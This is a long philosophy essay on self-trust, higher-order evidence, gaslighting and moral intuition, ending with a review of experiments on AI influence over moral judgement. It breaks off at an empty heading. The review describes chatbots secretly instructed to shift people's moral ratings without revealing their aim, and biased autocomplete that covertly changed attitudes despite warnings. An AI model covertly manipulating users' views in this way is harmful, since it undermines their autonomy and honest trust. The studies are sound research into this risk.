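1. The correct rules of reasoning tell her to believe that she has enough fuel. The warning changes none of the figures, so the rules still tell her this.
2. If the warning defeats her belief, another correct rule tells her to suspend judgement.
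3. So correct rules tell her both to believe it and not to believe it.

One solution is to say that there is only one correct rule, with every exception built in. Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that people could state such a rule or be guided by it. Another is to accept that the pilot faces a dilemma and will be irrational whatever she does, but then it is hard to explain why suspending judgement is the better choice. A third is to rank the rules and put caution above arithmetic. But the pilot might get evidence that she is applying the ranking wrongly, and she would then need a further rule to deal with it. Either she will always need another rule, or some rule at the top is immune to doubt.

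Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can stay rational even when the believer has strong evidence that it isn't. She still considers a pilot who ignores the warning *unreasonable*, because people who ignore such evidence have a habit that tends to lead them away from truth and knowledge.

This argument matters to every theory of entitlement with a no-defeaters clause, because if Lasonen-Aarnio is right, that clause can't cover every piece of evidence that one is reasoning badly. But Conee replies in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that some theories of higher-order defeat escape the main argument. Skipper argues in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas* that one can accept such defeat without the epistemic dilemmas.

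Schechter, in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, considers the milder suggestion that the pilot's belief is justified and she merely has an excuse for checking it. He objects that an excuse can't explain why she would be *irresponsible* not to check. If she should check because it was partly luck that she reasoned correctly, then not checking is a failure to believe responsibly. Since Enoch and Schechter connect justification with responsibility, they have a good reason to say that the warning removes her justification.

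All parties agree that the pilot should not simply fly on, but they disagree about how to describe her belief if she does. This disagreement matters less than it seems to someone deciding whether to rely on their own reasoning, because they can't sensibly act on a belief that is rational but unreasonable to hold.

### Small risks over a long argument

A person can have some doubt about her reasoning without suspecting hypoxia. Hume thought that even in mathematics "all knowledge degenerates into probability", because people know they make mistakes. Locke compared a long proof to a face reflected from one mirror to another, growing dimmer with each reflection.

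Schechter uses this idea against an attractive principle: if a person competently deduces something from a single justified belief, she is justified in believing the result. He imagines a very long chain of simple deductions, each of which starts from the conclusion of the one before. The thinker makes no mistakes, but she knows that people do. Suppose she gives herself a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping at each step, and that slips are independent of one another. The chance that she has made no slip is 0.999 multiplied by itself once for every step:

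| Steps | Chance of no slip |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 700 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

The ten-line proof about √2 is safe by this measure. But after a thousand steps, the thinker should expect to have made a mistake somewhere, even though she has no special reason to doubt any particular step. Her conclusion might still be true, since faulty steps sometimes lead to true conclusions, but she has no other evidence for it. Schechter argues that her confidence should fall very slightly with each step, so even a simple, correct deduction can lose a little justification.

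A known error rate can greatly reduce the confidence a mathematician is entitled to have in the conclusion of her proof, even if it is not evidence that something is wrong with her in particular. She is entitled to take each step, but not to be sure of the last line. Mathematicians deal with this by checking proofs and comparing their conclusions with examples and with what experts would expect.

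Such checks can also go wrong, and Schechter thinks that ideally people would allow for mistakes in using every rule, including the rules for allowing for mistakes. But nobody can do this for every rule at once, and too much checking may introduce more errors than it removes, so at some point a person has to follow a rule without checking it. He suggests that this point depends on the person's mental resources, so an adult has to check more than a small child does.

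### Beliefs with a suspicious history

Some doubts concern where a belief came from. A religious woman may realise that she would have had a different religion if she had grown up in a different community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers count such a realisation as higher-order evidence too, and cites Elga, Roger White and Katia Vavova.

In *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, a reply to Elga, Schechter asks what someone should do on learning that an irrelevant factor partly caused her belief. Such a factor has no bearing on whether the belief is true or on whether she has evidence for it, and it produces confidence without supplying any evidence. A belief can depend on luck without having this problem. A doctor may know anatomy only because she won a scholarship, but the scholarship also led her to the evidence.

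White doubts that the history of a belief is much cause for worry in itself. He thinks the religious woman should worry mostly because thoughtful people in other communities disagree with her. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, argues that learning where a belief came from can by itself reduce its justification. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, begins with the familiar charge that someone believes something only because she is, say, a liberal or a Christian. Because such influences are common, some philosophers conclude that many of our beliefs are unjustified, while others conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Vavova takes a middle position, arguing that a person should revise her belief to the extent that she has good independent reason (reason that doesn't rely on the belief in question) to think she is mistaken.

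Vavova's rule is weaker than the demand that a person have independent reason to think herself *reliable*. For example, if someone sets aside everything she remembers, she has no good reason to think her memory is reliable, so under the stronger demand she would have to stop trusting it. But she has no good reason to think it unreliable either, so under Vavova's rule she may keep trusting it.

Entitlement theorists have to reject the stronger demand for basic methods, because meeting it would require evidence that they say nobody needs. Vavova's rule suits basic methods better, and it can still require people to revise their beliefs. In Christensen's example, a credible psychologist tells someone that she underestimates the competence of people with certain accents. She then has good reason to think that she is mistaken and that her estimates are too low.

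The religious woman's case is less clear. She can't show that her upbringing misled her without assuming something about which religion is true. But she can see, without relying on her faith, that communities teach their children incompatible religious beliefs. This gives her some reason to think upbringing is a poor guide to religious truth. The strength of that reason depends on what else she may take into account, such as arguments for her religion that she has examined for herself. If her upbringing also shaped her judgement of those arguments, she may have to set that judgement aside as well.

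Sometimes a belief's suspicious history should lead a person to investigate before she gives the belief up. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant factor causes real worry but doesn't justify abandoning the belief. This description fits cases of a known error rate better than cases of proven impairment. So even without a defeater, she is not always entitled to leave the matter alone.

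### When every faculty is suspect

The pilot could call ground control because she had reason to doubt her arithmetic but not her hearing. Suppose instead a doctor tells a patient that her new drug damages every kind of thinking, including the ability to weigh warnings like this one. If the patient concludes that she should not trust her reasoning, she has used reasoning to reach that conclusion. If she rejects the conclusion for that reason, she can trust her reasoning again, but then the doctor's warning again gives her reason to doubt it.

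An argument from David Lewis seems to rule out some doubts of this sort. He compared a person's way of forming beliefs to a magazine that rates consumer products. If the magazine also rated consumer magazines, it could not coherently recommend a rival's product ratings over its own. Schechter adapts the argument to basic rules of inference. If someone's rules led her to conclude that one of them was untrustworthy, following them would require her both to use that rule and not to use it. So perhaps nobody can be justified in believing that one of her own basic rules is untrustworthy.

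Schechter finds the argument striking but suspects it fails. Suppose a man watches a video of someone making one blunder after another with a basic rule, and concludes that the rule is unreliable. Then he recognises the person as himself. It would be very strange if he had to withdraw his conclusion. If the argument were right, each of us would also have to think that our own basic rules are as good as any available alternative, though there is good evidence that other people's are not. Schechter thinks the evidence may sometimes require a person to hold beliefs that do not fit together, though he calls this a radical view and isn't sure of it.

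Even if Lewis's argument works, it protects only the rules from doubt. The patient can accept that modus ponens is a good rule and still fear that the drug is making her misapply it. Most everyday doubts about one's own mind are of this kind.

If Foley is right about the sceptic, the patient can't dismiss a doubt about her whole mind just because it relies on the faculties in doubt. Vavova's rule might seem to restore her trust, because once she sets aside all her thinking, she has no independent reason left to think she is mistaken. But the rule would then let her disregard a warning about her whole mind, even though a less serious warning about her memory alone would still count against her memory.

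Someone who doubts their own reliability may have no stable attitude to take. Christensen discusses a navigator, from a paper by Andy Egan and Elga, whose decisions about which way to turn are reliably wrong, even when he tries to correct for this. He can escape by suspending judgement. But in another version, he also knows that whenever he suspends judgement, the right way is left. If he suspends judgement, he has reason to believe that he should turn left, but if he believes that, he has reason to think it false. Wright accepts something similar for decisions. He holds that an agent with reason to think that a general presupposition of deliberation fails in her situation must regard herself as unable to decide rationally, at least for the moment.

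Schoenfield (2022) argues more generally that deliberation aimed at truth can't settle whether to give up a belief one doubts. When people doubt a belief, they consider how things look with it set aside. Sometimes they give up the belief on that basis, and sometimes they keep it despite seeing that this perspective favors giving it up. If Schoenfield is right, the patient can't reason her way either to regaining trust or to abandoning it.

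A person cannot reach total self-distrust by argument and then comfortably maintain it. This limit on doubt supports entitlement less than an entitlement theorist might hope, because it does not show that her mind is working and gives no new warrant to someone whose mind is not. In practice, evidence of impairment seldom gives a person reason to distrust all of her reasoning. If she can still follow a doctor's warning, she usually has enough judgement left to ask someone else for help or to postpone a decision.

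### When someone plants the doubt

In the 1944 film *Gaslight*, a husband hides his wife's belongings and tells her she has lost them. When she notices the gas lamps dimming, he persuades her she is imagining it. Her mind is sound, but she comes to believe it is failing. *Gaslighting* now means trying to make someone distrust her own memory or judgement in this way. The philosopher Andrew Spear emphasises that gaslighting has an epistemic side and does not work by pressure alone, because the victim may have what look like good reasons to doubt herself.

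Her evidence is the kind that normally defeats an entitlement. It is specific, concerns the current state of her mind, and comes from someone who sees her every day. DeBenedetto and Peruzzi (2026) observe that such evidence can lead people to give up even reliably formed beliefs. On Christensen's view, she should trust her memory less unless she has reason to suspect her husband, just as the man who was immune to the drug should trust his answer less. On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, her beliefs about the lamps may still be rational, but she might be unreasonable to keep them.

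Both results are uncomfortable because they seem to criticise the wife if she resists. But she can be right to doubt herself and still be the victim of a deception, and she is no more at fault than someone who believes a skilful forger. It does follow that another person's lies can take away someone's entitlement even when her faculties are working perfectly.

However, she can lose this entitlement only for the abilities that the evidence calls into question. A few missing objects are a reason to doubt her memory of where she put things, not her eyesight or her judgement of people. She can write down where she leaves a brooch, or ask someone else whether the lamps have dimmed. In the film, a detective sees them dim too, which gives her independent evidence that her senses are sound and that her husband's word is unreliable.

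If the husband goes further and persuades her that she can't trust her judgement about anything, he also undermines her reason for believing *him*. She relied on her own judgement when she took him to be honest, and on her own hearing and memory for what he told her. She may still defer to him out of fear, habit or a loss of confidence, but the doubt gives her no more reason to trust him than to trust herself.

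## Whether the entitlement covers moral reflection

The wife in *Gaslight* could ask someone else whether the lamps had dimmed. If her husband had persuaded her that she was a poor judge of right and wrong, asking would have helped less, because the answer would have been another moral judgement. Moral thinking, like memory and inference, seems impossible to check without using it.

McMahan (2013), in *Moral Intuition*, defines a moral intuition as a moral judgement that a person doesn't infer from her other beliefs. Someone who imagines a cat being tortured judges at once that it would be wrong, without consulting a theory. An intuition can also come slowly if the case is complicated, and teaching can affect it; many people's intuitions come partly from a religious upbringing. Other philosophers use the word for an act's *seeming* wrong, and an act can seem wrong even to someone who doesn't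 believe it is.

Moral reflection starts from intuitions and looks for principles that explain them. McMahan suggests that someone unsure about abortion could start from her confident belief that killing a person is much worse than killing a mouse. It also seems worse to kill a dog than a mouse, apparently because the dog loses more by dying. But it doesn't seem worse to kill a genius than a dullard, or a young adult than an old one. So the wrongness of killing people must depend on more than how much they lose. Once she has a better idea of what it depends on, she can ask whether a fetus has those features.

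### What a deliberator cannot do without

Enoch and Schechter count normative intuitions, which are about what one ought to do or has reason to do, among people's basic methods. They also count deliberation among the projects people are required to pursue. Nobody who acts can really give up deliberating, since a person who stops still ends up with one option or another.

Suppose a woman's elderly father wants to keep living alone after two bad falls. Doctors can tell her how likely he is to fall again, but not how much his independence matters compared with his safety. If her sense of what matters is worthless, no amount of medical information will lead her to a good decision. So relying on that sense seems to meet the last-hope condition. It meets the success condition only if her sense of what matters is good enough to guide her, which Enoch's critics dispute.

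McMahan discusses philosophers who think we should find the correct moral theory first, without using intuitions to test it. Richard Brandt, for example, held that an act is wrong if it breaks the moral code that fully rational people would support for their society. McMahan objects that such people might choose whatever code made them most comfortable, even if it was bad for animals. Anyone who doubts the theory for this reason is relying on an intuition about animals. Philosophers also have no agreed criteria for when a moral theory is justified, so it is unclear what could support one if intuitions could not.

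This defence works better for normative intuitions in general than for moral ones. To deliberate, a completely selfish man needs to judge that pain is bad for him and that a better job is worth a longer commute, but perhaps not that he owes anything to other people. Enoch and Schechter's account covers his moral intuitions only if deliberating well includes considering other people, which is plausible but which he would deny.

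### What Wright's conditions allow

Suppose the woman concludes that it would be wrong to move her father against his will, presupposing that her moral judgement is working properly. Wright's second condition is that any attempt to justify a presupposition must rest on others that are no more secure. She could consult wise friends or test herself on easier cases, but she would need moral judgement to tell which friends are wise and which answers are right. So the condition seems to hold for her moral judgement as a whole.

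The entitlement doesn't cover every intuition. Cullity's *As You Were?* describes a study in which Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at the word "often". Those people then judged actions described with the word to be wrong. We have to assume that the word makes no moral difference to call this a distortion, but that assumption is far more secure than the intuitions it discredits. These intuitions fail Wright's test for the same reason as the dice at Newmarket. It is less clear whether his first condition is met. It requires that there be no sufficient reason to think the presupposition untrue, and disagreement or a bad upbringing might supply one.

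In Wright and Davies, Wright lets people trust modal intuition without entitling them to Lewis's theory of possible worlds. By the same reasoning, if moral judgement meets both conditions, the woman may trust her judgement that moving her father would be wrong without being entitled to any theory of moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes several such theories. Moral realists think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. On a crude form of subjectivism, someone who says that eating meat is wrong only reports that she disapproves of it. Non-cognitivists think moral convictions are more like desires than beliefs.

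This limit matters more in ethics than elsewhere. Wright assumes that we broadly agree about what a faculty does and what it is about. People who disagree about whether it is snowing roughly agree on what would make one of them right, but philosophers disagree about whether anything makes a moral judgement right. So the entitlement seems conditional. If there is something for moral judgement to get right, the woman may trust that hers is working. That may be enough for her to make a decision, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks there is nothing to get right.

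The other theories give different results. On Burge's view, she is entitled to her moral intuitions only if she has a reliable moral competence, and she may be unable to tell whether she has one. Dretske's view would cover only intuitions that a responsible person can't help accepting, such as the one about the cat. Peacocke would want an explanation of why moral intuitions tend to be true. In *How we know what ought to be*, Wedgwood (2006) tries to give one. He argues that normative intuitions by their nature have a weak connection to the truth. He concludes that it is rational both to rely on them and to correct them by working towards what John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person has adjusted her principles and intuitions until they fit together.

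### The moral evil demons

A moral evil demon would give its victim false moral intuitions but, unlike the sceptic's usual demon, leave her eyesight, memory and logic alone. She might find it admirable to humiliate prisoners, reflect on this for years and never notice anything wrong. *The moral evil demons* (Wedgwood 2010) uses such demons to represent real influences, such as culture and upbringing, that could lead people into systematic moral error they could not detect.

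These demons are a problem for anyone who thinks that moral questions have one right answer for everybody. If two thoughtful people disagree at the deepest level, at least one of them is wrong, and perhaps neither can tell which. Some philosophers say that each should suspend judgement unless she has independent evidence that the other is unreliable. Wedgwood rejects this requirement because he thinks that what it is rational for someone to believe depends only on her own mental states. His argument is roughly this:

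1. A person's own intuition can lead her directly to a moral belief, without her first forming a belief about the intuition.
2. Another person's intuition can't do this. She can only learn that he has it and then reason about what that shows.
3. So she can't trust his intuitions in the way she trusts her own, and nothing can require her to.
4. She may therefore have a "fundamental trust" in her own intuitions, without independent evidence that they are reliable, and need not extend it to his.

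Wedgwood thinks someone who faces moral disagreement has to take it into account. The disagreement may make it rational for her to be less confident, but she can keep her belief if her own intuitions and other mental states support it coherently.

He applies the same idea to a person's future. Suppose he learned that he would one day find it admirably tough-minded for the police to torture people suspected of serious crimes. He thinks this news alone would make it rational to expect his moral judgement to get worse. He could use his present intuition about torture to conclude this, even though his later self would disagree.

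The argument also implies that the demon's victim is rational to keep her beliefs if they fit her intuitions and she has reflected on them carefully. Burge would say that she is at most blameless, since a corrupted competence produced her beliefs. So even if Wedgwood is right that people can rationally keep their moral beliefs in a deep disagreement, he has not shown that those beliefs amount to knowledge.

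### Dancing intuitions

Mogensen (2016), in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*, reaches the opposite conclusion about *brute conflicts*. These are disagreements that come only from different intuitions, not from either side's ignorance of the facts or bad reasoning.

1. We may rely on our own moral intuitions without first having evidence that they are reliable.
2. At the most basic level, it makes no difference whose intuition it is.
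3. So when someone learns that another person has a moral intuition, she gets as much reason to believe it as if she had it herself.
4. So if two people's intuitions conflict, each has equal reason to believe either side, and should suspend judgement unless something else favours one of them.

Foley argued from self-trust to trust in others by pointing to evidence that other people's minds are like ours. A moral disagreement weakens that argument because it is evidence that their minds differ from ours. Mogensen's argument avoids this problem because it doesn't use evidence that minds are similar.

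Wedgwood can reply that an intuition's weight depends on whether a person *has* it or only *knows about* it, and that he never said an intuition matters more because it is one's own. Mogensen tests this reply with a case in which both intuitions belong to the same person. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track with one person on it. In the Loop Case, devised by Judith Jarvis Thomson, the side track leads back to the five, so turning the trolley saves them only because it hits that one person and stops.

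Someone reads the trolley case carefully, and it seems to her that the bystander may turn the trolley. After a break, she reads it again just as carefully, and now it seems to her that the bystander may not. She *has* only the second intuition and remembers the first. So on Wedgwood's view, she may side with the second unless she has independent evidence that her earlier intuitions are reliable. Mogensen thinks she should suspend judgement. If that is right, an intuition she only knows about can count as much as one she has.

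Mogensen thinks she should suspend judgement only about this trolley case. If the reason were that she had discovered that her way of judging such cases is unreliable, she should also stop trusting her intuitions about the others. Mogensen agrees with Wedgwood about torture, but for a different reason. In Mogensen's view, Wedgwood would know that either his present or his future self must be badly wrong. He could rule out obvious bias in himself now, but he would know nothing about what was going to happen to him.

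Someone might still say that people must trust their own past and future intuitions but not other people's. Mogensen replies with a thought experiment based on Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. A dying woman learns that surgeons will transplant half of her brain into another body. The person who wakes up will have her memories and character, and will think that the bystander may turn the trolley. On one common view, this person will be her unless the surgeons also successfully transplant the other half into a different body, since two people can't both be her. If only her own intuitions counted, news of a second successful transplant would take away her reason to think that the bystander may turn the trolley, which Mogensen finds bizarre.

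### Where the two arguments part

Wedgwood and Mogensen agree that a person may trust her own intuitions without evidence, and neither gives an intuition extra authority just because it is hers. They disagree about whether knowing that someone else has an intuition can give a person the same reason for belief as having it herself.

The trolley example doesn't settle this. The woman knows that a few minutes earlier she was awake, sober and reading just as carefully, so she has reason to think her earlier intuition was about as good as her later one. Wedgwood can accept that she should suspend judgement for that reason. Mogensen says our verdict doesn't depend on adding such evidence, but it is hard to imagine the case without it. The woman would have much less evidence of this kind about a stranger.

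But Wedgwood's argument also proves less than he needs. Even if the woman can't base a belief directly on someone else's intuition, that intuition may still be a defeater for hers. The pilot learned of her hypoxia only from a monitor, but that was enough to undermine her arithmetic. Harman (2015), in *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics*, points out that an argument about a particular case has a premise about the case, not a premise that everyone agrees about it. This is true, but disagreement could still undermine the woman's conclusion, just as the monitor reading undermined the pilot's arithmetic without being a premise in it.

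It seems that another person's conflicting intuition always gives someone a reason to be less confident, and that the strength of this reason depends on what else she knows about him. If they have agreed on most things and he seems careful and unbiased, she may have to suspend judgement. If she knows only that he has the intuition, she probably doesn't have to.

If other people's intuitions count, agreement counts too. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to torture a cat for fun, so one person who sincerely disagrees gives little reason to doubt it. Disagreement weakens a moral belief most when opinion is divided. But a thousand people who learned a view from the same preacher provide little more support for it than the preacher does.

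### Disagreement, testing and upbringing

More evidence or more careful reasoning usually settles disagreements about what people saw or whether a proof is valid. But some philosophers think many moral disagreements are *radical*, meaning they would continue even under ideal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a possible example from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who found that certain kinds of violence were more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They attributed this to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. John Doris and colleagues tentatively conclude that ignorance of the facts doesn't explain this difference.

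Moral realists explain many disagreements in other ways. People who disagree about the death penalty may have different beliefs about its effects. Self-interest also distorts moral thinking, and many people have hardly reflected on their views. Parfit added that people have been doing secular moral philosophy for only a short time. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, criticises the popular claim that ignorance of the facts explains many false moral beliefs. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, examines several arguments from disagreement against realism and finds that some clearly fail.

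Disagreement doesn't prevent people from being entitled to trust their moral intuitions, since the entitlement doesn't require evidence that others agree. But disagreement makes the entitlement easier to lose on questions that divide careful people, such as the Loop Case.

The lack of an independent test doesn't block the entitlement to trust moral judgement, since entitlement doesn't depend on tests, but it does leave moral judgement with weaker support overall. Modern physics contradicts many commonsense beliefs, and McMahan thinks we accept this because physics predicts events and gives us control over nature. No moral theory has support of this kind. A person can check her eyesight by touching things, but if she misjudges what she owes her father, nothing need happen to reveal the mistake. Someone who trusts her eyes also soon acquires a great deal of evidence that her senses agree with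 one another, whereas people's moral intuitions may fit together only because the same upbringing produced them. Kelley argues that people would notice if a method they depended on were unreliable, but this argument fails for moral reflection because people could go on making the same moral mistake for centuries.

Upbringing affects people's moral judgements far more than it affects what they see. Peter Singer once suggested that we disregard all our particular moral intuitions, on the assumption that they come from discarded religions, warped views of sex or customs that a group once needed to survive. But Cullity's discussion suggests that learning what caused a judgement undermines it only if the best explanation of the judgement doesn't depend on its being true. If a man thinks it fine to underpay his servants because it saves him money, the explanation has nothing to do with whether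 it is fine. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary intuitionism*, recommends using such doubts to separate the more reliable intuitions from the biased ones. He thinks that abstract, formal intuitions about value and obligation often survive these doubts better than intuitions about particular situations, and that relying on them would probably lead us to revise much of ordinary morality.

If a moral intuition has a suspicious origin, the entitlement to trust it is easier to lose. On Burge's view, a suspicious origin can also prevent someone from having the entitlement at all, because it requires a reliable moral competence that her upbringing may never have given her.

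Some philosophers extend this worry to morality as a whole. They argue that people evolved to make moral judgements because doing so helped them live together, and would have made such judgements whether or not any moral facts existed. Cullity replies that moral facts may be facts about social cooperation, in which case evolution could have made us sensitive to them. This may be right, but it is a theory of what moral facts are, so Wright's entitlement doesn't cover it. Anyone who uses the theory to defend moral intuition has to argue for it.

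### How reflection overturns an intuition

Suppose a man grew up in a place where people expected a man to hit anyone who insulted him in public. A stranger insults him in a car park, and it strikes him as right to hit the stranger. That evening he thinks it over:

1. He tries to explain his intuition by the principle that people may defend themselves. But it would have seemed just as right to hit the stranger if he had been too frail to hurt anybody, so self-defence doesn't explain it.
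2. He tries the principle that people may use force to protect their reputation. But if a classmate mocked his daughter, it would seem plainly wrong for her to break the classmate's nose, and he can't think why her case should be different.
3. He reads Cohen and Nisbett's explanation of the custom. Many settlers in the South were descended from herders, for whom a reputation for violence made it less likely that someone would steal their cattle. This explains why hitting the stranger seemed right to him, whether or not it was.
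4. He is much surer that it is wrong to injure someone who threatens nobody than he was about the stranger. He concludes that he shouldn't have wanted to hit him.

Hitting people who insult him may still *seem* right to him, just as a straight stick in water still looks bent, but he is no longer entitled to rely on that intuition.

He is still entitled to rely on moral reflection, since he used it to correct himself. He relied on his intuition about his daughter in the second step and on a firmer intuition in the last. If no intuition had any authority, he would have had no reason to give up the one about the stranger. McMahan observes that even Singer's arguments often appeal to common intuitions. So a person is entitled to reflect on her intuitions only if she is entitled to give some of them weight. But she can lose her entitlement to any particular intuition, or to a whole group that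 came from the same doubtful source, and still be entitled to keep reflecting.

This practice doesn't guarantee agreement. Another man might be surer about honour than about the wrongness of injuring harmless people, and revise his views in the other direction. Reflection corrects an intuition only if the person has better ones to compare it with, so the demon's victim could reflect as carefully as anyone and only make her false beliefs fit together better.

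Evidence about how people reason can also cast doubt on the practice itself. According to research by Jonathan Haidt that Cullity discusses, people typically reach a moral judgement first and look for reasons afterwards. If someone's reflection only ever supplies reasons for what she already thinks, it doesn't test her intuitions and shouldn't make her more confident. The man in the car park changed his mind in spite of his pride, which is some evidence that he was doing more than making excuses. A woman who has reflected for years without giving up any comfortable opinion has reason to suspect that she has only been making excuses. She might do better to discuss her views with people who grew up elsewhere, since they are less likely to share her intuitions and more likely to ask her to defend them.

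## What experiments show about AI influence on moral judgment

People can now discuss their moral views with chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on enormous amounts of writing to produce text. Since 2023, several research groups have tested whether these systems change people's moral and political opinions, whether people notice, and whether warnings help.

### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

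In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral eight minor wrongs were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly, and in another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again.

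Four conversations were about the act. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5 by asking questions and offering comparisons, without revealing its aim. The other four were small talk, for example about cats and dogs. Forty-seven people rated the acts again 14 to 16 days later.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
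|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Small talk (control) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages come from the 26 people who had all three kinds of conversation and came back for the follow-up. Among all 47 people, the chatbot's case for leniency lowered the average rating from 7.48 to 6.98, and it was 6.81 two weeks later. So the stricter arguments shifted ratings by about a point and a half, and the lenient ones by about half a point. Neither moved the average rating past the middle of the scale. The conversations had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted the wrongdoers punished.

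The paper's largest effect size, which measures the change in ratings relative to how much they vary, is 2.069 in the abstract but 2.269 in the results. Both look too high, because dividing the average change by the pooled spread of the two sets of ratings gives a little under 1. The changes in points are a safer guide. The abstract also describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the second and third ratings did not differ significantly.

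Regression to the mean is a more serious worry. People who give an unusually high or low rating once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, whatever happens in between. Since the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, this tendency could look like persuasion. The control group's average can't show it, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out.

In their supplement, Teng and colleagues therefore separate the high control ratings from the low ones. Immediately after the conversations, only the ratings that the chatbot had argued against had changed, so regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the immediate shift. But two weeks later the high control ratings had fallen too, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed roughly where they were, so the gap between them had narrowed. Measuring how much of the two-week change the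 chatbot caused would require comparing the first rating with the last in both groups, but the supplement compares only the second with the last.

The small talk is also a weak control, because five minutes of thinking about a teacher with a ruler might make people's views more moderate even if nobody tried to persuade them.

### Arguing from rules or from outcomes

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem of regression by choosing the direction of influence at random. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and another that argued from what would produce the most well-being overall.

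The researchers used twenty dilemmas. In half, harming someone would lead to a better outcome overall, and in the other half it wouldn't. Comparing a person's answers to the two kinds let them estimate separately how strongly she objects to harm as such and how much weight she gives to outcomes.

In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and answered again, and two weeks after that they answered alone again. Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other unchanged. After the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their objection to harm and by 0.98 in the weight they gave to outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences had fallen to 0.53 and 0.73.

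This is better evidence of a lasting effect than the Hong Kong study provides. But people answered the same twenty dilemmas at the end, so some may have remembered their earlier verdicts. The experiment also had no human arguing the same case, so it can't show that a chatbot is unusually persuasive. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) also lacks a human comparison. More than 30 per cent of its participants completely reversed a moral judgement after reading a model's counterargument.

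In their second experiment, Lyu and colleagues asked 274 Americans about eleven proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, such as mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. They estimated that the rule-based chatbot made people less willing to vote for each of them by strengthening their objection to harm. The outcome-based chatbot had no significant effect of this kind on any policy. The researchers had predicted this null result, because people who care about outcomes can still disagree about what the outcomes will be. The estimates for the rule-based chatbot are indirect, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random but only measured people's moral leanings. Something else could therefore explain why those leanings go with opposition to the policies.

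### A philosopher, a bad adviser and some squirrels

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested what makes AI moral advice persuasive. They used everyday dilemmas, including one in which someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

In their first study, 189 people in the UK read advice that GPT-4o had written, some of it recommending the selfish option and some the unselfish one. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but they were no more persuaded by the advice when they were told it was his.

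In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI for help with problems of their own choosing. It gave half of them useful answers and the other half absurd ones, such as recommending daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. The people who got absurd answers rated the advice very poorly. Yet when the chatbot then advised them about the laptop or a used car, its advice influenced them as much as it influenced people who had received useful answers.

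In the third study, 663 people received a recommendation to take the selfish option, accompanied by good reasons, no reasons, or nonsense, including a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels. Good reasons were no more persuasive than giving no reasons. On a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (unselfish), the average for these two groups fell from 25.3 to 16.9. The people who read nonsense moved about 7 points toward the unselfish end. The researchers had not predicted this backfire when they registered the study, and they advise caution about it.

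They conclude that people accept a recommendation if it seems good enough and nothing about it looks obviously wrong. Krügel and colleagues also found in 2026 that ChatGPT's advice about a life-and-death dilemma was no more persuasive with a justification than without one. But the comparison between good reasons and none is imperfect, because the advice without reasons restated the dilemma, including the $300 offer, and the extra money is the main reason to sell online. The study might also have missed a small advantage for good reasons.

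### Suggestions in the margin

A writing assistant can influence people without giving advice. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those who used an assistant that suggested text biased towards one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

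Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people, first reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* and then published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty while an assistant suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, by almost half a point on a five-point scale according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. In the second experiment, the researchers measured attitudes weeks earlier so they could compare each person's views before and after, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

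The shift appeared even in people who used none of the suggested text, so reading the suggestions seems to have been enough. The researchers told some people beforehand that the assistant might be biased and told others afterwards, but neither message significantly reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped", though the messages could have had a small effect that the experiments didn't detect. A person who learns that a suggestion was biased may still have no idea how much it influenced her.

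### Following a machine into error

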